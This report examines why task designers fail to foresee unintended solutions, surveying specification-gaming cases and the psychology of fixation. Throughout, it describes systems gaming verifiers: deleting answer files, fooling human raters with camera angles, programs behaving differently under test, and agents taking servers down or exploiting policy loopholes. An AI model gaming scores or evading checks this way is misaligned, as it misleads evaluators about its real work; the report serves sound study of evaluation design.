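# Why task designers fail to foresee solution paths: intended-path bias and search asymmetry

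## Intended and unintended solutions: what a task asks for and what it accepts

AI developers train and test their systems on tasks. Each task has an instruction, an environment to act in, and a verifier (the tests, script or judge that decides whether an attempt passes). Whoever writes any of these parts is the task's designer. Designers regularly find that a system has earned a full score without doing what they meant, often by a method they hadn't considered. This is puzzling because they know the task better than anyone else does.

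Designers may fail to foresee solutions partly because they think about a task in terms of the solution they already have in mind. This report calls that tendency "intended-path bias", which is not an established term in psychology but covers several effects that psychologists study under other names. Another reason may be that a designer considers a handful of routes, while the searcher (whatever is looking for a passing solution) may try thousands, and one missed route is enough for an unintended solution to pass. This report calls that difference the search asymmetry. Weighing either explanation requires a clear idea of what an unintended solution is, and people tend to use the term for several different problems.

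### The parts of a task

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. Many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works in steps, using tools such as a command line and choosing each action based on the result of the last one. A harness is the shared code that runs the agent, the environment and the scoring across many tasks.

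Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A verifier can check either, and that choice limits which mistakes it can catch. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution, a worked answer that passes, to prove that the task is solvable and the scoring works.

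Tasks are used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a "fitness function", and builds the next generation from altered copies of the better scorers. In both methods, the designer's intentions affect the search only as far as the score reflects them. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. People who work on language models more often call this "reward hacking", at least when a reward is used for training or scoring.

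### Two sets of solutions

An attempt at a task includes the steps taken as well as the final answer. The intended set, *I*, contains every possible attempt the designer would endorse after seeing exactly how it went. This includes the reference solution and every other legitimate way of doing the job, even those the designer never considered. The accepted set, *A*, contains every possible attempt the verifier passes. An unintended solution is a member of *A* but not of *I* (*A* \ *I*), and an exploit is a concrete case of one.

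It is much easier to find out what is in *A* than what is in *I*. The verifier is usually code, so running it on an attempt shows whether that attempt is in *A*. Membership in *I* depends only on the designer's judgement, and the designer has not yet considered most possible attempts. A reference solution shows that the two sets share at least one member, but not how much of *A* lies outside *I*.

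Software tests nearly always leave some of the intended behavior unchecked. Looking back on GenProg, their system for automatically repairing buggy programs, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that tests are partial by nature, and that it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies a partial specification without meeting the full, unwritten one. This shows that such programs exist, but not that a searcher will find one.

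### The sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are patches, is a simple example (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013, *Current challenges in automatic software repair*). The user supplies a faulty program and two groups of tests: at least one that the program currently fails, which captures the bug, and others that it passes, which capture behaviour worth keeping. These tests are the system's only representation of what the program is for. GenProg generates random patches that delete, insert or replace statements. It runs the tests on each patched program and computes a weighted count of passes, in which the bug tests usually weigh more. Patches with high scores become parents of the next generation. The process stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

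Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked that the output was sorted. Weimer (2013) reported in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that GenProg's repair was to output the empty set every time.

A correct sort has to meet two conditions. Each item in the output must be no smaller than the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. The tests covered the first condition. An empty list meets it trivially, since there is no pair of items that could be in the wrong order. The second condition was an assumption. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2:

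| What the program returns | Would the designer endorse it? | Does the order test pass it? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (and it sorts every other input correctly) | Yes | Yes | In both sets |
| An empty list | No | Yes | *A* only: unintended solution |
| 1, 1, 1 | No | Yes | *A* only: unintended solution |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | No | In neither set |

The second condition was probably left out because it seemed too obvious to state. A human programmer asked to repair a sort would not make it return an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the case and attributes the problem to people writing test cases with human coders in mind.

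Weimer adds that more tests produced a better repair. The table gives some idea of how much one added check would help. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would exclude the empty list but still accept 1, 1, 1. The guidelines at the end of his talk include asking, when writing tests for a repair tool, whether the empty program can pass.

### Whose view decides

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating in a way that fits the two sets well. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* says that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task is implemented, solving it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that improperly reveals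 the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. GenProg's empty list corresponds to grader gaming.

Under this definition, the evaluator's intent determines whether a solution counts as cheating. On the *Background* page for the same publication, NIST explains that a model can cheat without breaking any explicit rule in its instructions, and that evaluators need not work out whether it understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome. A definition that required a broken rule or such understanding would miss the sorting case, because nobody had forbidden an empty list and an evolutionary algorithm understands nothing. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

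A definition based on the evaluator's intent is vague wherever that intent is vague. Krakovna and colleagues concede that desirable and undesirable novel solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. The distinction also depends on the evaluator's purpose. If researchers use an old video game only to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, they argue, a loophole in the game is unimportant. Exploiting that loophole is a failure for someone who wanted the game played properly.

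An airline-booking task shows that the intent behind a task can be open to dispute. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted different flights. The airline's policy ruled that out, and the designers expected a refusal. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy let any passenger change cabin, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights. The verifier marked this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the route legitimate, but grants that finding a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes a harsher description of the conduct as "loophole exploitation" that stopped once the policy stated its intent to prevent any path to a modification. The same steps can therefore be read as good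 work that the verifier wrongly rejected or as an attempted exploit that it correctly rejected.

### Cases that are easy to confuse with exploits

A solution can be surprising and still belong to *I*. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a more recent case, in which a task gave the model a drawing of a machine part to rebuild in 3D but deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing. The model wrote its own computer-vision code to extract the geometry from the raw pixels, then reconstructed the part. It did what the task asked, which was to build the part from the drawing, although a high score reached by a route few people would have predicted can look like an exploit.

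GenProg also produced unexpected repairs that were legitimate. One of its repairs to the program OpenLDAP removed a faulty loop. Removing it limited a certain kind of tag to 127 values, which the developers' fix did not do. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenLDAP defines only 30 such tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. A verifier that required a match with the developers' fix would have rejected a working repair.

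Verifiers also often make the reverse error, *I* \ *A*, and reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests taken from the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. In a further 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description had not mentioned. OpenAI calls these last tests "wide", although they make the accepted set smaller. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model tended to fail,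 so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500, so the overall rate is at least that high.

Both errors can occur in one benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, are broken. The Decoder reports that one task's description called for a single space but its hidden test required two, so a system that followed the description would fail. Other tests were shallow enough to pass incomplete work.

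Memorised answers are harder to classify as intended or unintended solutions. OpenAI found that, for certain tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem, evidently because the material had been in the training data. A recalled fix may be correct, but it is weak evidence that the model can repair software. The designer could not have prevented this by thinking harder about the tests, because the tasks came from material that models had already trained on. Memorisation is therefore best kept separate from exploits, and CAISI likewise distinguishes it from looking up the answer during the test. Looking up the answer is an unintended solution even if the submitted code is correct, because the agent takes a route through the environment that the designer would not endorse.

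A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests checked for a parameter that the description did not explicitly require. The model had seen the answer, and its reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

### Never imagined, judged unlikely, or left open

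The designer of a task may have foreseen an exploit that later turns up. They may have thought of the route and judged that no system would take it, or known about it and left it open because closing it would have taken too much time or money. Strictly, it is a failure of foresight only if the designer never imagined the route. Wrongly judging a route unlikely is an error of estimation, and leaving a known route open is a decision that may have been sensible.

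Krakovna and colleagues describe the unimagined kind when they write that false assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Weimer's team, for example, expected some of GenProg's candidate programs to loop forever during testing and prepared for it, but did not expect infinite loops during compilation, the earlier step that turns source code into a runnable program. Such loops occurred with programs that are used to compile themselves.

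Estimates of which solutions are unlikely to be found can also go out of date. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. A designer may correctly judge that no current system could find a gap and leave it open, but the next model might find it.

On CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through one specified software vulnerability. CAISI learned that some had instead taken the server down by generic means, which the scoring system counted as success. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the revised instructions, under which doing this still ends the task but counts as a failure. Agents could still take this route, so CAISI relied on the written rule and a review of the logs while it worked on adopting a hardened version of the benchmark. Broad restrictions can rule out legitimate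 methods. An earlier prompt had barred agents from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it quite reasonable for them to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do.

A log of the exploit looks the same in all of these cases. Telling them apart requires evidence about the designer, such as notes from before the release or a warning that somebody had already filed, and that evidence is often missing. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report what the sorting test's designers had considered. The most likely explanation is that they never thought of an empty list, but the only evidence for this is how odd the answer was.

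## What the recorded lists of unintended solutions show

The sorting program that returned an empty list is one of dozens of cases that researchers have gathered into public collections. These collections are the obvious place to look for assumptions that designers get wrong, but how people compiled them limits what we can conclude from them.

### Who compiled the lists, and how

Lehman and colleagues published what they believed was the first collection of its kind, 32 anecdotes from digital evolution, a field that runs evolutionary processes on computers. It appeared online in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. They compiled this "greatest hits" collection, as they called it, from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. They sorted the anecdotes into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging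 (where evolution exploits a bug), results that legitimately exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and convergence with biology (where results resemble living things). Only the first two categories are about unintended solutions.

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started a public spreadsheet of specification gaming in April 2018. She merged several existing lists, including one by the writer Gwern Branwen, and accepts new cases through an online form. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the spreadsheet had around 60 examples by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy saved in 2024, has 62, dating from 1983 to 2021. Later versions also include language models that gamed evaluations. The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues comments on this spreadsheet and adds no separate collection. It uses the examples to illustrate possible causes, such as badly designed intermediate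 rewards, incomplete descriptions of the outcome, mistaken human feedback and simulator bugs.

In August 2026, Dharna, Lu and colleagues published *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection. It presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues took the other ten from interviews and publications, sometimes checking details with the people concerned. They mostly left out staged tests, such as whether a model will resort to blackmail, because they wanted surprises that turned up while researchers were working on something else. The collection also includes successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The research group AI Impacts has another list, which it introduces as "highly incomplete".

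The cases below fall into four groups, devised for this report, according to what the designer seems to have assumed: that the measure captures the goal, that the simulator is accurate, that the data contain no accidental patterns, or that the solver cannot interfere with the scoring system.

### The measure stands for the goal

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's body evolved together with a small neural network that drove its joints. To get creatures that could move over land, Sims scored each one on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

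A rough calculation shows why taller creatures scored higher. A rigid pole that tips over about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height. A pole 10 metres tall covers 5 metres in its ten seconds, an average of half a metre per second, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much without any ability to walk. To foresee this, Sims would have had to think of the starting pose as a store of energy and notice that evolution could enlarge that store, since it controlled the body as well as the movement. He fixed the task by giving each creature time to release this energy before he began to reward motion.

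Peter Krcah later built on Sims's work with a different simulator, breeding creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over.

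| What the creature does | Does it jump? | Score by centre of gravity | Score by the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small body springs off the ground | Yes | Modest | Modest |
| A tall tower stands still | No | High | Zero |
| A tall pole turns upside down | No | High | High |

Krcah's repair dealt with the tower he had seen but still assumed that the height of a single point shows whether a body has left the ground. To foresee the tower, he would have had to ask what a creature scores before it moves. He would also have had to realise that the block that starts lowest, which the new measure tracked, need not stay lowest. Scoring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment would have been closer to the goal, because that height stays at zero until the whole creature is in the air. Even this measure would have relied on the simulator working correctly. In Sims's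 experiments on jumping, creatures that knocked two of their corners together in a certain way triggered an error that threw them upwards.

A 2017 robot-arm task had much the same gap. The arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue block. These conditions may have been easy to leave out because they are obvious to anyone picturing a stacked block.

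Another common mistake is to reward progress that an agent can collect repeatedly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing. Dharna and colleagues observe that the same reward might have been harmless on a course with a different layout. To foresee the result, designers therefore had to examine the scoring rule together with the targets' positions and their reappearance.

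In a later benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back on some units. The agents let the shields recover to damage them again. The designers knew the game, but to foresee this they would have had to connect the rule that shields grow back with the reward for damage.

### The simulator is faithful

When Sims turned to swimming, he calculated motion in small time steps with a simple method. It worked well for typical movement, so he had reason to trust it, but its errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. To foresee this, Sims would have had to ask which movements the method got wrong, however odd they looked, and whether any of those errors would push a creature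 forwards.

Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing experiment of 1997 failed in a similar way. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop a plane on an aircraft carrier, and rewarded it for keeping the forces on the plane and pilot low. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious only because the results were too good for such a hard problem. The programs were creating forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring treated as a very gentle landing. To foresee this, Feldt would have had to consider what the simulator did with forces that no sensible braking system would apply.

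In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI researchers built in a physics simulator, agents moved by applying a force to themselves. The simulator allowed this even when they weren't touching the ground, and seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A person designing such a game would naturally imagine players walking, and the force would seem a harmless way to program that. An earlier version had no outer boundary, so hiders could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders learned to push ramps through the new outer walls so that seekers couldn't use them.

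### The data hold no accidental pattern

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They evolved networks for a foraging task in which each network met a series of objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them. The researchers randomised which objects were edible in every generation, so that each network had to learn this during its lifetime rather than inherit the answers.

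The researchers were surprised to find that some high-performing networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, yet seemed to be learning which objects were poisonous. As Lehman and colleagues recount, food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat and abstain in turn by reversing whatever its most recent reward had been. This rule worked indefinitely, though it would have been right only about half the time if food and poison had been equally common and in random order. The researchers could therefore learn nothing about forgetting from these networks. Randomising the order solved the problem.

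This case is one of the more informative in the lists because the designers had thought about shortcuts and blocked the one they foresaw, inherited knowledge. To catch the other, the alternating order, they would have had to ask what besides an object's appearance could predict whether it was safe to eat. Alternating is a natural way to present equal numbers of two things, so they may not have noticed that they were choosing an order. A control network with its sensors disconnected should have scored no better than chance, so testing one would probably have exposed the pattern.

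Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with mutations. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but the programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in real time and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

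Ofria's first repair, like Krcah's, removed the exploit he had found but left another open. The test's constant inputs were an accident, which he could have spotted by comparing the test with the normal environment. To foresee the second exploit, he would have had to consider that an organism's behaviour might vary from one occasion to the next, in which case a single test proves little.

### The scoring apparatus is out of reach

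In another experiment with GenProg, the program-repair system from the sorting case, researchers scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files. The test gave full marks when a file was missing, so the deletion raised the scores of all the other candidates too. To foresee this, the designers would have had to think of the answer files as part of the programs' environment and ask what the comparison would do if a file disappeared. A designer who is imagining a program trying to produce the right output has no reason to consider either point.

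An unintended solution can also succeed by misleading a human evaluator. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Everyone involved knew what grasping looked like, but to foresee this solution they would have had to ask what else could look the same from a single fixed viewpoint. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

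### Other ways of sorting the cases

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained, and call the boundary between them fuzzy. A case's category can depend on how the researchers fixed it. In early runs of the StarCraft benchmark, agents learned to leave the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over their units, and their reward rose. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment problem because the researchers changed the boundary of that area, but say it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised the agents instead. Sorting cases by the assumption the designers overlooked avoids this difficulty, because under either fix they had made the same assumption, that agents would stay in control of their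 own units.

Sorting these cases by mistaken assumption is difficult because some involve more than one. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would generate a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They got one that scored almost perfectly by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Their mistake about the measure was to treat a signal that looked stable over a two-millisecond sample as evidence of an oscillator. They also assumed that the circuit could use only the parts they gave it. This second mistake resembles those in the simulator cases, except that the experiment used real hardware and the mistake concerned its physical surroundings.

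*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they act: surface features of an answer, such as its length; hidden shortcuts, such as made-up reasoning; the evaluator; or the surrounding tools, tests and observation channels. The last group includes camera-angle tricks, whereas Dharna and colleagues discuss the robot hand as a case of flawed rewards. The two classifications are based on different questions. Knowing where an exploit acts helps designers decide what to protect, but it doesn't identify which of their beliefs left the gap open.

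The lists differ on what counts as an exploit. In 2015 a team led by Antoine Cully used an evolutionary algorithm to find fast gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without using its feet at all, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as an unexpected but valid solution. Years later, other researchers removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid robot's trial when it fell, and the robot learned to slide along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this case among exploited environments and describe the elbow-walking robot as a similar exploit.

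### The lists as evidence

The lists can't show how often designers miss an unintended solution, because they include some tasks with known exploits but don't record how many tasks were examined. Lehman and colleagues received 90 stories, but nobody knows how many experiments ran without a surprise. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but note that this too would depend on self-report. Some audits do report a total, such as *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which confirmed exploits in 331 of 1,860 tasks.

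Selection distorts the lists. Dull exploits are probably under-represented, because a lens 20 metres thick, or a set of carbon atoms all piled onto one point, makes a better story than a test that accepts a slightly wrong answer. Lehman and colleagues also report that many surprises go unrecorded because researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked, and that reviewers often punish papers that do otherwise. Krakovna's spreadsheet grew slowly after 2020, probably more because people sent in few cases than because few occurred.

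The collections are also far from independent. Of the 62 entries in the saved copy of the spreadsheet, 14 cite Lehman and colleagues as their source, and at least three more describe cases that also appear in their paper. At least six of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* were already in the spreadsheet. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote the 2026 collection. When the boat race or the robot hand appears in several places, it is usually the same report repeated.

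The quality of the individual reports varies. Lehman and colleagues went to the original researchers because stories passed on by word of mouth get distorted, and Dharna and colleagues did much the same. But many accounts rely on what someone remembered years later, and hindsight bias can change how foreseeable an exploit seems. The spreadsheet has looser standards. It cites a tweet for a robot vacuum cleaner with no rear bump sensors that learned to drive backwards, and a web forum comment for an image classifier that learned from the location of files on a disk. Another entry describes an agent making a key reappear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game.

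A few well-documented cases are still enough to show that unintended solutions happen, and the lists also give good evidence that the same mistakes recur. Sims's evolved creatures fell over to gain speed in 1994, and in 2018 a reinforcement learning agent that could alter its own body grew very long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Evolution and reinforcement learning work differently, so a quirk of one method can't explain both cases. In 1999, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it, much as the boat later circled its targets. But part of the recurrence may come from the tasks. Walking robots and video games are standard tests in the field, and researchers who set similar tasks will tend to leave similar gaps.

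The lists contain much less information about the designers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that people often expect a model to approach a task roughly as a human would, and so leave constraints unstated. This fits many cases, but the anecdotes weren't collected to test it. They usually start when something strange appears on the screen, and include little about what the designer had considered beforehand. Experience seems to help somewhat. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though a new simulation can still surprise them. A designer can know that a task probably has a loophole without knowing where it is. Krcah may have pictured only creatures that jumped, or he may have thought through several ways to cheat his second measure and missed the one evolution found.

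## How a known solution keeps people from seeing others

Krcah had only an expected behaviour in mind when he wrote his second measure. Many designers have already written a reference solution, and those who haven't usually still have some route in mind.

People who have a workable solution tend to keep thinking about whatever relates to it, and can miss alternatives they would otherwise have found. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s and call it fixation. When it comes from familiarity with a method, they also call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

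### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water using three unmarked jars. The same method solved all the early problems. In one problem, jars A, B and C could hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the target was 100. Participants could fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After five problems like this, they had learned the formula B − A − 2C.

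A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20, according to DePaul University's *The water jar problem*. The formula still worked, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the largest jar was unnecessary. Filling the 23-quart jar and pouring off enough to fill the 3-quart jar also left 20 quarts.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants missed the shorter method on problems of this kind. This alone isn't very worrying, because the longer method gave the right answer. But Luchins then set a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The longer method gives 42 here, and only A − C works. 64% of participants found no solution, compared with 5% of a control group that had not done the five practice problems. So the shorter method was easy to find for people who had not learned the longer one.

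A designer usually has only one reference solution, so it matters how little exposure is enough to keep people from seeing other solutions. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems, then two problems that could be solved by the practiced method or a shorter one. Of the students with no practice problems, 76% used the shorter method both times. After one practice problem, only 22% did, and after ten, nobody did. The drop after one problem is large, but the reported percentages imply that this group had only nine students.

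Eight of those nine students solved the problem that the long method could not solve. Failure became common only after 40 practice problems, when 57% failed. A brief exposure to the long method was apparently enough to make students overlook an easier one while the long method still worked, but it hardly hindered them once it stopped working. A task designer's reference solution keeps working, so even brief exposure to it may make the designer overlook easier solutions.

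Fixation can also be hard to prevent. In the opening of a 1950 paper, reproduced by the software company Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and his wife Edith describe most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as ineffective. The reminder "Don't be blind" had some success. More than half of the participants who received it used the simplest method on the remaining problems.

### The candle and the box of tacks

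Karl Duncker's candle problem shows a different kind of fixation. Participants get a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and must attach the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below. One solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often miss this because they see the box only as a container for the tacks. They solve the problem more easily if the box is empty when they receive it.

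Duncker called this functional fixedness. In the candle problem, the obstacle is the object's usual use rather than a practised method, as it was for the water-jar participants. GenProg's designers may have made a similar mistake by seeing the answer files only as something to compare outputs with.

An older experiment suggests that asking for more solutions doesn't always help. Maier (1931) hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Whenever someone found a way, he asked for a different one. He mainly wanted to see whether they would tie a weight, such as a pair of pliers, to one cord and set it swinging. Of 61 participants, 24 thought of this unaided, 23 did after hints, and 14 never did. These figures don't show whether the earlier solutions got in the way or the swinging cord was simply hard to think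 of.

### Where chess players look

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of expert chess players to find out what happens during fixation on a known solution. The players were two groups of Candidate Masters, who are about three standard deviations stronger than the average rated player. Each player had to find White's shortest route to checkmate.

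One group saw a position with two solutions. The first was a smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White sacrifices the queen to trap the black king behind its own pieces, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three. The second group saw the same position with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move win. If only the first group missed the three-move win, the difficulty of that win could not be the reason.

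The researchers picked out the squares that mattered for only one of the two solutions and measured how long each player looked at them. They analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately and divided the time between into four equal parts, which let them compare players who took different amounts of time.

Nobody in the first group found the shorter win, but everyone in the second group did. The players in the first group all said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate. But *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and that they spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the shorter win. Players in the second group looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares at first, then focused on the relevant ones shortly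 before announcing the solution.

The researchers conclude that a familiar pattern directs attention to the features that fit it. People then notice mostly information that supports their first idea, while believing they are considering alternatives.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of thought, however. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) point out in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that a player may look back at familiar squares to work out how a new move would affect them. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices problems in which a familiar-looking move lay in one corner of the board and the best move lay elsewhere. Their results support the main finding, but also show when the effect weakens.

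In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it and kept looking at the corner of the board it involved. The nine experts who chose better moves gradually looked away from that corner. In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that seeing that the familiar move would fail may have prompted players to search for another. Only one problem had a good familiar move, so other differences between the positions may also have contributed.

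### Skill, practice and time away

The experiments in *Inflexibility of experts* showed how fixation varies with skill, which the 2008 eye-tracking study couldn't do because its players were all of similar strength. In the first experiment, 34 strong players looked for the shortest win in the position with two solutions. Those who missed it then tried the version without the smothered mate. A separate group of 24 weaker players tried only that version.

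| Level (number of players) | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master (6) | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
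| Class C (8) | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, Candidate Masters did no better than average players did without it. Across skill levels, this familiar solution lowered performance by the equivalent of about three standard deviations of skill. A player that much weaker than an opponent normally has almost no chance of winning a game.

The Grand Masters also noticed the smothered mate first, but found the shorter win after a median of seven more seconds. The players who failed searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, so they made no less effort. They had no time limit, and the experiment doesn't show whether searching for several more minutes would have helped.

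In a second experiment with four other positions, International Masters and Grand Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. All of these players found the best move in a fifth position, where it was easier to find. Fixation therefore depends on how hard the alternative is for that person to find, as well as on their general skill.

Expertise may help less when it is in something other than the problem being solved. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Wiley in which people who knew more about baseball did worse on word-association puzzles whose clues misleadingly suggested baseball. They note that these people were experts in baseball, not in the puzzles. Similarly, someone who designs a programming task may be an excellent programmer but have little experience defeating tests. The chess results suggest that such experience would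 be more useful for finding exploits than programming expertise.

People who learn about one alternative may still miss the others. In an earlier chess study by Pertti Saariluoma, 10 of 12 players missed both shorter wins in a position that also had a smothered mate. He then had half the players practise one of the shorter wins and half practise the other. When they saw the original position again, they found the win they had practised but still missed the other. A designer who studies a known exploit might similarly get better at spotting that exploit but still overlook others.

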